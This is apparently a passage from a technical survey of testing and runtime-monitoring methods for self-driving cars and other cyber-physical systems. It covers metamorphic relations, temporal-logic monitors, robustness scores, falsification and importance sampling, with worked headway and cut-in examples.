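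Two wrong answers can still satisfy a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues use $e^{a} \cdot e^{-a} = 1$ as a relation for a program that computes $e^x$. A faulty program that computes $2^x$ also satisfies it, because $2^{a} \cdot 2^{-a} = 1$. For $a = 0.3$, it returns about 1.23 and 0.81 instead of 1.35 and 0.74, but the product is still 1. Similarly, a pedestrian detector can pass by missing the same pedestrian in a clear photograph and in a foggy version of it. Metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so an oracle that uses them is partial.

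*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray, 2018) made the idea well known for self-driving cars. It added effects such as rain, fog and blur to road images, checked that the steering angle stayed nearly the same, and found thousands of cases in which the angle changed too much. Such checks need to allow small differences. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts an extra object into the laser scans that several vehicles share, and checks that the perception system reports the old objects plus the new one. Requiring exact equality produced many false alarms, because the positions of the old objects drifted slightly.

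Valle and colleagues tried five relations on their robot arms:

| Change to the test | Expected effect on the arm's path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym ("pick" with "grab") | Almost none |
| Add an irrelevant object | Almost none |
| Change the brightness of the light | Almost none |
| Negate the instruction ("don't pick the apple") | A clear change, or no movement |
| Move the target object | A change roughly in proportion to the move |

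They measured the difference between two paths with the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and both can vary their speed but not turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both walk their whole path.

The experiment covered five models, two robots and four tasks. It started from 1,864 runs in which the simulator's oracle had reported success. Each run got all five changes, which made 9,320 new runs, and the task failed in 4,295 of them (46%) according to the simulator's oracle. The number of metamorphic violations depended on the threshold:

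| Threshold | Violations | Violations in which the task also failed | Task failures without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 3,655 (51%) | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 2,519 (56%) | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 1,418 (62%) | 2,877 |

The violation counts are limited evidence about the robots because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. As expected, roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of the runs were then violations. A violation is also weak evidence that the task failed. With the threshold at 0.1 metres, the task failed in 51% of the runs with a violation, compared with 46% of all runs.

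But the metamorphic relations were supposed to catch more than failed tasks. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half flagged by each type of oracle. The simulator's oracle mostly found tasks that the robot hadn't finished. The relations also caught shaky movements, collisions and needlessly long paths, often in runs that the simulator's oracle had passed. This is good evidence that checking only whether the robot finished its task isn't enough, but much weaker evidence of how many of the thousands of violations were real faults, since the experts saw only a small sample, chosen partly for variety.

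A relation can itself be wrong. The irrelevant object produced the most violations in most settings, which Valle and colleagues read as a sign that the models overreact to clutter. But the object was only 10 centimetres from the target, so an arm might have a good reason to go around it.

Somebody also has to think of the relations, and Barr and colleagues considered automating this step the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations from traffic rules and then generates the changed driving scenes. Three experts rated how well each relation matched its rule. This check is sensible because a misread rule would cause the test to report correct driving as a violation.

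### Variants of the same question

Language models also give different answers to variants of the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. (The answer is four.)

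The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family. When one success in four tries was enough, they reached 100%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two ways of scoring a family ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

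The benchmark has an answer key, so it doesn't need a metamorphic oracle. But its results suggest that such an oracle could find many of the best models' remaining errors, because most of these errors are lapses on questions the models can answer. If a model counts four mugs on one try and three on the next, we know without a key that at least one count is wrong.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. Those trials took place in May and June 2026. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release in November.

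### Disagreement between models

A tester can also keep the input fixed and change the system. This is differential testing, which applies the idea of the pseudo-oracle to existing programs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) gave the same inputs to several neural networks trained for the same task, and searched for small changes to the inputs that made the networks disagree. When one network steers left and another steers right on the same image, the tester has reason to suspect at least one of them, without anyone having to label the image first.

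Disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether the difference matters. Yousefizadeh and colleagues make this point about successive versions of a self-driving system, where an update may improve the driving or make it worse. Their method, CoCoMagic, therefore combines differential testing with metamorphic relations. It searches for a driving scene and a change to that scene for which one version breaks a relation much more severely than the other. This shows whether the update made the car more or less consistent in that situation. In tests on the driving system Interfuser in the Carla simulator, CoCoMagic found a larger number of distinct, severe differences between versions than simpler search methods.

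Engineers can also run several models in parallel during operation and take the majority answer. Barr and colleagues describe this as N-version programming, and it works only to the extent that the versions make different mistakes. For example, if a cyclist is partly behind a van and two of three detectors miss the cyclist, the majority answer will be that the road is empty, even though the third detector was right.

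Comparing models' answers has a serious weakness, because networks that learned from similar data may well have the same blind spots. Kelly and colleagues report that models from several companies fail the question about the coffee mugs. If two of them give the same wrong number, comparing their answers will not reveal the error. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, unless somebody has measured how often they fail together.

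### Consistency over time

On the road, a car can't repeat a cut-in with different lighting to see whether it would drive the same way. It could run its detector twice on the same image, once with an artificial change, but this takes more computing time than comparing successive outputs from a single run.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call their version of this a model assertion, a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and indicates when an error may have occurred. For example, an assertion can fire when an object in a video rapidly changes class. If a detector labels it a lorry, then a bus, then a lorry again within three tenths of a second, at least one label is wrong, because lorries don't turn into buses. An engineer who knows this can write the assertion without knowing what was actually in the video.

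Kang and colleagues evaluated assertions on four tasks with data from video, laser scanners and electrocardiograms. The assertions found errors that the models had made with high confidence. A monitor that raises an alarm only when a model's confidence is low would miss these errors. When the models were retrained, choosing examples to label from the flagged data cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing them by the model's uncertainty.

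Consistency checks work best on intermittent errors. If the detector picks up the car that is cutting in, misses it for one frame and then picks it up again, an assertion can catch the gap. It can't catch the error if the detector misses the car in every frame, because the outputs are then consistent.

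## How an oracle gives a verdict before the run is over

After every event, an online monitor has to work out whether the trace so far shows whether the property holds. One event can be enough, but some properties can't be settled by any finite trace, and engineers can identify these from the formula before the system runs.

Many monitors use linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. A formula in this logic describes one step of a trace and the steps that follow it. Besides "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), it has four operators for time:

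- $\Box p$ ("always $p$"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $p\ U\ q$ ("$p$ until $q$"): $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.
- $\bigcirc p$ ("next $p$"): $p$ holds at the next step.

### Rewriting a formula after each event

The NASA tool JPaX, which checked some of the traces in the rover and spacecraft experiments, doesn't store the trace. It stores only a formula, which it rewrites after each event. If $F$ is the current formula and $e$ the new event, $F\{e\}$ is what the rest of the run must satisfy. Artho and colleagues give four rules:

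$$\begin{aligned}
(\bigcirc F)\{e\} &\rightarrow F \\
(\Box F)\{e\} &\rightarrow F\{e\} \wedge \Box F \\
(\Diamond F)\{e\} &\rightarrow F\{e\} \vee \Diamond F \\
(F\ U\ F')\{e\} &\rightarrow F'\{e\} \vee (F\{e\} \wedge F\ U\ F')
\end{aligned}$$

Here the long arrow means "becomes". Under the second rule, "always $F$" holds only if $F$ holds from this event on and "always $F$" holds from the next event on. A simple fact such as "the light is red" becomes true or false as soon as the event arrives.

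Their example is a traffic light that must show yellow between green and red:

$$\varphi = \Box(\text{green} \rightarrow (\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}))$$

Suppose the first event is green. The rule for "always" gives $(\text{green} \rightarrow (\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}))\{\text{green}\} \wedge \varphi$. The condition "green" is true, so the part after the arrow now has to hold. By the rule for "until", that part becomes "yellow now, or else not red now and still $\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}$". The light is neither yellow nor red, which leaves $\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}$ as a new obligation alongside $\varphi$. The next events work in the same way:

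| Event | Formula after the event |
|---|---|
| green | $(\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}) \wedge \varphi$ |
| yellow | $\varphi$ |
| red | $\varphi$ |
| green | $(\neg\text{red}\ U\ \text{yellow}) \wedge \varphi$ |
| red | false |

The first red does not violate the formula because the required yellow came before it. The second red comes straight after a green, so the formula becomes false, and no later event can change that.

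With this method, JPaX checked 100 million events against the traffic-light formula in under three minutes. In *Rewriting-Based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, Roşu and Havelund (2005) also tried applying the textbook definition of the logic directly to a stored trace. Checking the negation of the same formula this way took about 1,000 seconds for 1,000 events and didn't finish overnight for 10,000. With the faster method, the stored formula can grow exponentially with the length of the original formula in the worst case, but the limit on its size doesn't depend on the length of the run.

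Rewriting sometimes reports a violation late. The formula $\bigcirc\bigcirc p \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc\neg p$ can never be satisfied, because it requires $p$ to be both true and false two steps from now, but the monitor reports the violation only when the third event arrives. To catch every violation immediately, the monitor would have to check after each event whether any future could still satisfy the formula, and Roşu and Havelund say this check takes a great deal of computation.

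The rewriting rules alone don't determine what an unfinished obligation means when a recording ends. Roşu and Havelund treat the last state as if it repeated forever. They rejected the simpler choice of making every fact false after the end, because some facts are opposites and can't both be false. For example, a level-crossing gate that isn't up must be down. But their choice can also produce a misleading verdict. If the recording stops just after the light turns green, the monitor treats the light as staying green and never turning yellow, so the verdict is "violated" even though the light may have been working perfectly.

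### Three verdicts

The remedy is the verdict "not yet decided". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict on a finite trace $u$ by considering every infinite way in which the run could continue. They had already proposed the idea in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006). If $\sigma$ stands for a continuation, then

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{satisfied} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for every } \sigma \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } u\sigma \models \varphi \text{ for no } \sigma \\ \text{not yet decided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

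Under this definition, a finite trace can show that "always $p$" is violated, but not that it is satisfied. One step without $p$ violates it, but even after a million steps with $p$, the next step could still break the rule. The reverse is true of "eventually $p$", which is permanently satisfied by one step with $p$ and stays open until that step occurs.

Some formulas can be either satisfied or violated before the run ends. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a C++ program that should not start any threads before it has finished initialising, written as $\neg\text{spawn}\ U\ \text{init}$. The property is violated if a thread starts first. If initialisation finishes first, the property is satisfied whatever happens later, so the monitor can switch itself off. Until one of these happens, the verdict is "not yet decided".

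The tool turns a formula into a state machine and labels each state with one of the three verdicts. It does all its analysis of possible futures before the run, so the machine reports a verdict at the earliest event that justifies it, even when rewriting would report it late. In theory, the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for 54 formulas from a widely used collection of real specifications, it was in the same range as the formula's length.

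### Properties that no finite trace can settle

The collection originally contained 97 usable formulas. For the other 43, the tool produced a machine whose only state was "not yet decided".

A monitor can never reach a verdict on some properties, such as "$p$ holds infinitely often" ($\Box\Diamond p$). After any finite trace, the run satisfies this formula if $p$ holds at every later step and violates it if $p$ never holds again. Both outcomes remain possible however long the trace is and however often $p$ has held.

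Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, after every finite trace, some further sequence of events could still lead to "satisfied" or "violated". A verdict therefore always remains possible, though a particular run may never produce one.

The traffic-light formula is monitorable because, at any time, a green followed by a red would violate it. A monitor can therefore catch a light that skips yellow, but it cannot catch one that stays green forever. Such a run violates the formula because yellow never comes, but after any finite part of the run, yellow could still come next. The documentation of Spot, a software library for temporal logic, uses a narrower definition, under which only safety properties are monitorable, meaning properties for which every violation shows up within a finite trace. The documentation gives a formula of the same shape as the traffic-light formula as an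 example that does not meet this definition.

Ordinary engineering requirements have the same problem. "Every request eventually gets a response", $\Box(\text{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{response})$, is not monitorable under either definition, because a missing response could always arrive later and a new request could always follow. One of the K9 properties, that drive2 eventually starts if drive1 succeeds, has this form. It was still useful in testing because each test ended and "eventually" could mean "before the end of the log", but a monitor on a car that is still driving has no such end point.

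### Deadlines

Metric temporal logic solves this problem by adding time limits to the operators, so that $\Diamond_{[0,5]}\,p$ means "$p$ holds at some point within the next 5 seconds". If $p$ hasn't held when the limit runs out, the monitor can report a violation at that moment. Similarly, "infinitely often" can become "at least once in every 10 seconds", $\Box\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,p$.

Thati and Roşu (2005) extend formula rewriting to operators with time limits. For a trace with one reading per second, the idea comes down to a countdown:

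$$(\Diamond_{[0,n]} F)\{e\} \rightarrow F\{e\} \vee \Diamond_{[0,n-1]} F \qquad\qquad (\Diamond_{[0,0]} F)\{e\} \rightarrow F\{e\}$$

After each reading that doesn't satisfy $F$, one second less remains. At zero, only the current reading can save the property.

Adding a deadline makes the requirement stricter. A response after 6 seconds satisfies "eventually" but violates "within 5 seconds", so the engineer who chooses the deadline is deciding how the system must behave as well as how to monitor it.

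It is also easy to write the wrong formula. VALU3S formalises the requirement that a voltage should rise from a low level to a high one within a time $T$ as "always, if the voltage is low, then it is in the middle range until, within $T$, it is high". Suppose the voltage stays low for a minute and then rises to the high level in less than $T$. The rise is fast enough, but the formula is violated because the voltage is low during that minute, not in the middle range. The time limit should start when the voltage leaves the low range.

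### Robustness

Headways of 0.99 and 0.2 seconds both violate a minimum of 1.0 seconds, but the shorter one is much more dangerous. Signal temporal logic, which is designed for such measurements, applies temporal operators with time limits to statements about numbers, such as "headway is at least 1.0". A monitor can compute how far a trace is from the boundary between satisfying and violating a formula.

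Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate the need for this with two oscillating signals. Both satisfy the rule that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. But one of them barely gets past 10, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail.

The signed number that separates such cases is called robustness. Fainekos and Pappas developed it for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and Maler developed versions for signal temporal logic in 2010. Write $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$. The definitions build it up from the individual measurements:

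| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x \geq c$ | $x(t) - c$ |
| $x \leq c$ | $c - x(t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi, t)$ and $\rho(\psi, t)$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of $\rho(\varphi, t)$ and $\rho(\psi, t)$ |
| $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |

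The value of "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, because both parts have to hold. "Always" applies "and" across time, and "eventually" applies "or" across time.

A positive robustness value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the trace violates it. A value of zero is inconclusive. If every measurement changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness, the verdict stays the same.

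The computed margin can be smaller than the true one but never larger, so any error is on the safe side. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0, with the rule that it must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule. But the computed margin is only 1, because it is the larger of the margins within each range, and both of those are 1.

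### A worked example: headway

The adaptive cruise control that Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman monitored had to restore a headway that had become too short within a set time. Take 1.0 second as the limit and 5 seconds as the deadline, and let $h$ be the headway:

$$\Box\big(h < 1.0 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,5]}\,(h \geq 1.0)\big)$$

The 5-second window includes the present moment, so this amounts to requiring that the headway reach at least 1.0 at some point in every 5-second window. The robustness at each second is therefore the highest headway from that second to five seconds later, minus 1.0. Here are eight readings, one per second:

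| Second | Headway (s) | Highest headway in the window | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | at least 1.1 | at least 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | at least 1.1 | at least 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | at least 1.1 | at least 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.95 | at least 1.1 | at least 0.1 |
| 7 | 1.1 | at least 1.1 | at least 0.1 |

"Always" takes the smallest value, so the robustness of the whole trace is −0.05. The violation begins at second 1, when the headway first falls below the limit. The violation isn't certain until second 6, because a reading of 1.0 or more at any second up to and including second 6 would have met the deadline. The headway recovers at second 7, one second after the deadline.

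Because the readings are taken once a second, the headway could have risen above 1.0 and dropped again between two of them. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, join the readings with straight lines. On that assumption, the headway is below 1.0 from second 0.8 to about second 6.3, or roughly 5.5 seconds, so the rule is still broken, with a robustness of about −0.055. Fainekos and Pappas prove more generally that a verdict on a sampled trace also holds for the continuous signal if the robustness is larger than any possible change in the signal between samples and the samples are close enough together for the formula's time limits.

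Donzé and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the number of readings, however long the window is. For "eventually", it keeps a short list of readings that could still be the highest in some window. After second 5, the list for our trace contains only 1.4 (from second 0) and 0.9 (from second 5). The algorithm has dropped the readings in between because none is higher than the latest 0.9 and all will leave the window sooner. At second 6, the 1.4 leaves the window and the new reading of 0.95 replaces the 0.9, so the maximum is 0.95.

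The robustness of −0.05 comes from the highest headway in the window, 0.95, because the formula only concerns how soon the headway recovers. If the headway at second 3 had been 0.1 instead of 0.7, the car would have come very close to a crash, but the robustness would still have been −0.05, so the value does not mean "almost safe". An engineer who cares about how far the headway drops needs a second property, such as "headway is always at least 0.5".

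Researchers have since proposed other measures, including some based on averages or timing. *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) proposes a general form for such measures and gives the conditions they must meet to be sound.

The car can also obey the rule while spending 80% of its time too close, if its headway repeatedly drops below 1.0 for four seconds and recovers for one. Signal temporal logic can't directly limit the total time for which a condition holds. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a formula is true and compares the total with a threshold. An engineer could require, for example, that the headway be below 1.0 for no more than 10 seconds in any minute. The paper defines robustness for the new operator and gives an algorithm for monitoring it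 online.

### Missing readings

During a run, the monitor doesn't yet have all the readings in a window, but it can calculate the best and worst robustness that the full set could produce. Suppose the headway sensor reports values from 0 to 3 seconds and a window opens at second 1.

After the first reading of 0.9, the highest headway in the window will be at least 0.9 and at most 3.0, so the robustness will lie between −0.1 and 2.0. The next four readings don't change either bound, because none is higher than 0.9. At second 6 the last reading arrives, and both bounds become −0.05.

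The monitor uses these bounds to choose among three verdicts. If the lower bound is above zero, the trace has satisfied this part of the rule. If the upper bound is below zero, the trace has violated it. Otherwise, the verdict is still open. If the headway had reached 1.2 at second 4, the lower bound would have risen to 0.2, and the monitor could have declared this part of the rule satisfied for this dip two seconds before the deadline.

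Knowledge about the system can narrow the bounds. If the headway can't grow by more than 0.2 seconds per second and is 0.7 at second 5, it can be at most 0.9 at second 6, so the violation is certain a second early. Using a forecast instead of a physical limit would give earlier warnings, but they could be wrong.

### Noisy and uncertain signals

The same arithmetic works for sensor noise. If each headway reading could be off by up to 0.1 seconds, the true maximum in the window from second 1 lies between 0.85 and 1.05, and the robustness between −0.15 and 0.05. The monitor can no longer report a violation, and waiting won't help because the uncertainty is in readings already taken.

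In a simulation, engineers may also be unsure about the system itself. *Generating Automated and Online Test Oracles for Simulink Models* (Menghi, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) describes a satellite model whose developers hadn't yet chosen the type of magnetometer and knew the accuracy of the sun sensors only to within 10%. The simulator runs such a model several times with different values for the unknown parameters, so one test produces several traces. It can also add random noise to the sensor inputs. A cautious engineer would judge the test by the trace with the lowest robustness, since any of the values might be the real one.

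The tool translates each requirement into an oracle that runs inside the simulation and gives a graded score. One requirement is that the satellite point within 2 degrees of its target from second 2,000 until the end of the day. Simulating a full day takes 84 minutes. An online oracle can stop the test after about two minutes if the satellite is still off target just after second 2,000, assuming the simulation runs at a steady speed.

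To make this possible, Menghi and colleagues restricted a richer logic that takes too much computation to check online. The resulting language is less expressive, but it could still express all 98 requirements in 11 industrial case studies. The case studies came from only two companies, but they are better evidence than textbook examples.

### When the formula is about a pedestrian

All of these methods assume that the monitor can find out, apart from some noise, whether the basic statements in a formula are true. For headway, a radar measures something close to the quantity in the formula. But the rule "the car always stays at least 20 metres from any pedestrian while it is moving faster than 30 km/h" refers to actual people on the road, and the monitor only has the detector's list of pedestrians.

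Robustness can make this worse. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h, and the monitor records the distance to the nearest reported pedestrian, or 200 metres if there is none. When the detector finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, the distance part of the rule has a robustness of −5. When it misses the same pedestrian, the recorded distance rises to 200 metres and the robustness to +180, so the most dangerous error gets one of the best scores. The guarantee about small changes is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't help here, because missing a pedestrian changes the recorded distance by a large amount.

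To be cautious, the monitor can treat an empty list as missing data. The distance could then be anything from 0 to 200 metres and the robustness anything from −20 to 180, so the verdict would be "not yet decided". But if the monitor did this for every empty frame, it could never confirm that an empty road is clear, so it needs other evidence of when the detector is unreliable.

Perception logics let engineers write precise formulas about the detector's output, including checks like the one for a lorry that is later labelled a bus. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, for example, adds variables for the objects in each frame, along with each object's class and the detector's confidence in it. A formula can then require that any object reported as a cyclist with high confidence must still be reported as a cyclist in the next few frames. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic also covers the regions that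 objects occupy in the image, so a formula can require that an object's box doesn't suddenly jump to the other side of the road.

Like those checks, they can't catch a pedestrian the detector misses in every frame, because "for every object in the frame" covers only the objects the detector reported. In a simulator or a hand-labelled recording, engineers can add the true objects as a second set and require that every real pedestrian within 30 metres appear in the detector's output within half a second.

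Păsăreanu and her co-authors model the controller and the vehicle, leave out the perception network, and calculate which sequences of network outputs would keep the whole system safe, so they don't need to define what is in the image. This gives the weakest sufficient condition on the network, and a run-time monitor can check the network's outputs against it. They tried the method on an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway, and found that the conditions were small enough for people to understand. They also estimated how often the real network would violate a condition, because a monitor that often interrupts a safe aircraft is not very useful.

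The guarantee holds only if the models of the controller and the aircraft are correct. The method also seems better suited to taxiing than to detecting pedestrians. An aircraft's position on the taxiway depends largely on where it was a moment ago and how it steered, so many wrong outputs will look implausible next to earlier ones. A pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van whatever the car did before, so an output of "no pedestrian" is as plausible in the frame where that happens as in the frames before it.

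## How a test generator finds the runs in which a system fails

A monitor can report a failure only if one happens during the run, and mature systems rarely fail. A test generator that picks situations at random may never produce a failing run. Many generators therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

In a much simplified cut-in, another car moves in front of a self-driving car while travelling 5 m/s slower, and the property is that the gap never drops below 2 metres. Suppose the self-driving car always waits 1.1 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by 5.5 metres before braking and 2.5 metres during it, so the self-driving car fails whenever the other car cuts in less than 10 metres ahead. The testers don't know this, only that the gap at a cut-in in ordinary traffic follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30 metres and a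 standard deviation of 5 metres.

A gap of 10 metres is four standard deviations below the mean, and a smaller gap occurs about once in 32,000 cut-ins. If each simulation takes 30 seconds, 1,000 random tests take more than eight hours and have a 3% chance of including a failure. For a 95% chance, the testers need about 95,000 tests, which take 33 days.

Measuring how often the car fails takes even longer. With $N$ random tests and a failure probability $p$, the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Reducing this error to 10% would take 3.2 million tests here, or three years. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give the example of an event with a one-in-a-million probability, which takes 10 billion samples to estimate with a relative error of 1%.

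*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In the example, any gap below 10 metres is a failure, the most likely failure is a gap just under 10 metres, and the probability of failure is about 0.00003.

### Robustness as a score

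Falsification is the search for an input that makes the system violate a property. It usually relies on robustness, the signed margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the property. In the example, the robustness is the smallest gap during the run minus 2 metres, which equals the gap at the cut-in minus 10. Cut-ins at 38 and 11 metres both get the verdict "satisfied", but their robustness values are 28 and 1, so the run with the shorter gap came much closer to failure. The generator can therefore try more inputs like those with low robustness until the robustness drops below zero.

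The method needs only inputs and traces, so it works the same way whether the controller is a neural network or ordinary code. Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, use a simulated car with an automatic transmission as one of their test problems. An input is a throttle signal and a brake signal, each with six constant levels lasting 5 seconds each, so the generator chooses 12 numbers. One property is that the speed stays below 120 for 30 seconds, and its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the run.

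Falsification works poorly if many different runs get the same score. If a simulator reported only whether the cars touched, cut-ins at 38 and 11 metres would look equally safe, and the generator would have to choose its next run at random. Peltomäki and Porres left out one benchmark because its robustness took only a few different values.

### The cross-entropy method

One widely used way to search is the cross-entropy method, which Litton and colleagues adapted to look for collisions between a self-driving car and a vehicle changing lanes. It repeats four steps:

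1. Draw a sample of inputs from a probability distribution.
2. Run the system on each input and compute the robustness.
3. Keep the fraction of inputs with the lowest robustness, called the elite set.
4. Refit the distribution to the elite set, and start again.

Suppose the generator draws ten gaps from the traffic distribution and keeps the lowest 30%:

| Gap at the cut-in (m) | 38 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 21 |
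|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (m) | 28 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Keep? | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The three elite gaps have a mean of 24 metres, so the generator draws the next sample from a distribution centred on 24 instead of 30. If each of the next two rounds also lowers the mean by 6 metres, it falls to 18 and then 12. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the gaps are below 10 metres. The generator would probably find a failure within 40 runs, compared with tens of thousands for random testing.

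This version keeps the standard deviation at 5 metres. The usual version also refits it, which can end the search too early. The elite gaps above have a standard deviation of only 2.4 metres, about half the original. If every round halved the standard deviation, the mean would move by 6 metres, then 3, then 1.5, and settle at about 18 metres without reaching a failure.

Real searches have many more variables. Litton and colleagues describe the other vehicle's path as a sequence of positions and accelerations, and refit a distribution for each.

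### Estimating how often the system fails

A third of the gaps in the fourth sample lead to failure, but that says nothing about ordinary traffic, because the generator chose them to be dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this. If $f$ is the probability density of an input in ordinary traffic and $g$ is its density in the search, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

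where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if input $x_i$ leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight of each failure. A gap of 9 metres is about 5,700 times as likely in the search distribution (mean 12) as in traffic (mean 30), so a failure at 9 metres counts as 1/5,700 of a failure.

In this example, about 530 weighted runs give the same 10% error as 3.2 million random runs. The cross-entropy method was originally a way to find a good $g$ for such estimates, and Kroese and colleagues describe it as adaptive importance sampling.

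The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of $f$, so the testers need to know how common each situation is in real traffic, which they don't need to know for falsification. The estimate can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the car also fails when another vehicle cuts in more than 45 metres ahead, because its software never detects vehicles that far away. Such cut-ins are more than 40 times as common as gaps below 10 metres, but the search distribution almost never produces one. The testers would get an estimate that looks precise but leaves out nearly all the failures.

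### Finding many different failures

A single counterexample proves that the system can violate the property, but it often doesn't show why. If a car leaves its lane on a wet, winding road at dusk, the cause could be the wet road, the bends, the low light or some combination. Failures on dry roads and at noon would rule out the wet road and the low light. A developer who has only one failing test may fix only that case and leave the underlying fault in place.

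Peltomäki and Porres aim for a generator that draws evenly from all the failing inputs, because one that kept repeating a single failing test would have a perfect failure rate. Their algorithm, WOGAN, approximates this with a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks. One turns random numbers into tests. The other, the critic, estimates how far the distribution of those tests is from the distribution of a set of examples, and training reduces this distance.

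WOGAN has no failing tests to learn from at the start, so it begins with 75 random tests and learns mostly from those with the lowest robustness. It first draws its examples from the lowest half of all tests so far, then gradually narrows this to the lowest tenth. As the network improves, it produces tests with lower robustness, which become the next examples. Another network, the analyser, predicts the robustness of each proposed test, so that WOGAN can discard unpromising ones without running them.

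Peltomäki and Porres tried WOGAN on 16 benchmarks, ten of them from ARCH-COMP 2023, a falsification competition. The other six test lane keeping on generated roads, half in the driving simulator BeamNG and half in a faster, simplified model called AmbieGen. They compared samples of tests from trained WOGAN generators with equally large random samples:

| Benchmark | Tests per sample | Samples with a failure, random | Samples with a failure, WOGAN | Variety of failures, random | Variety of failures, WOGAN |
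|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, speed below 120 | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Transmission, speed below 35 in the first 4 seconds at low engine speed | 1,500 | 98% | 100% | 4.2 | 451.4 |
| Engine fuel control | 1,500 | 90% | 42% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 1,500 | 6% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| AmbieGen, simplest roads | 300 | 22% | 88% | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| BeamNG, most complex roads | 300 | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 14.3 |

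The variety score appears to be the average number of groups of dissimilar failing tests in a sample. (The paper defines it as a fraction, but many of the values are far above 1.)

WOGAN found failures more reliably than random testing on six of the 16 benchmarks, equally reliably on eight and less reliably on two. The gain in variety is more impressive, especially on the transmission. But WOGAN drew these samples after training, which had already used as many runs as the sample itself. The comparison is therefore fair for a team that will reuse the trained generator many times, but it unfairly favours WOGAN for a team that needs only one set of tests. WOGAN also never found a run that broke the 120 speed limit, whereas four of the competition's tools found one in every attempt.

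### Searching around near misses

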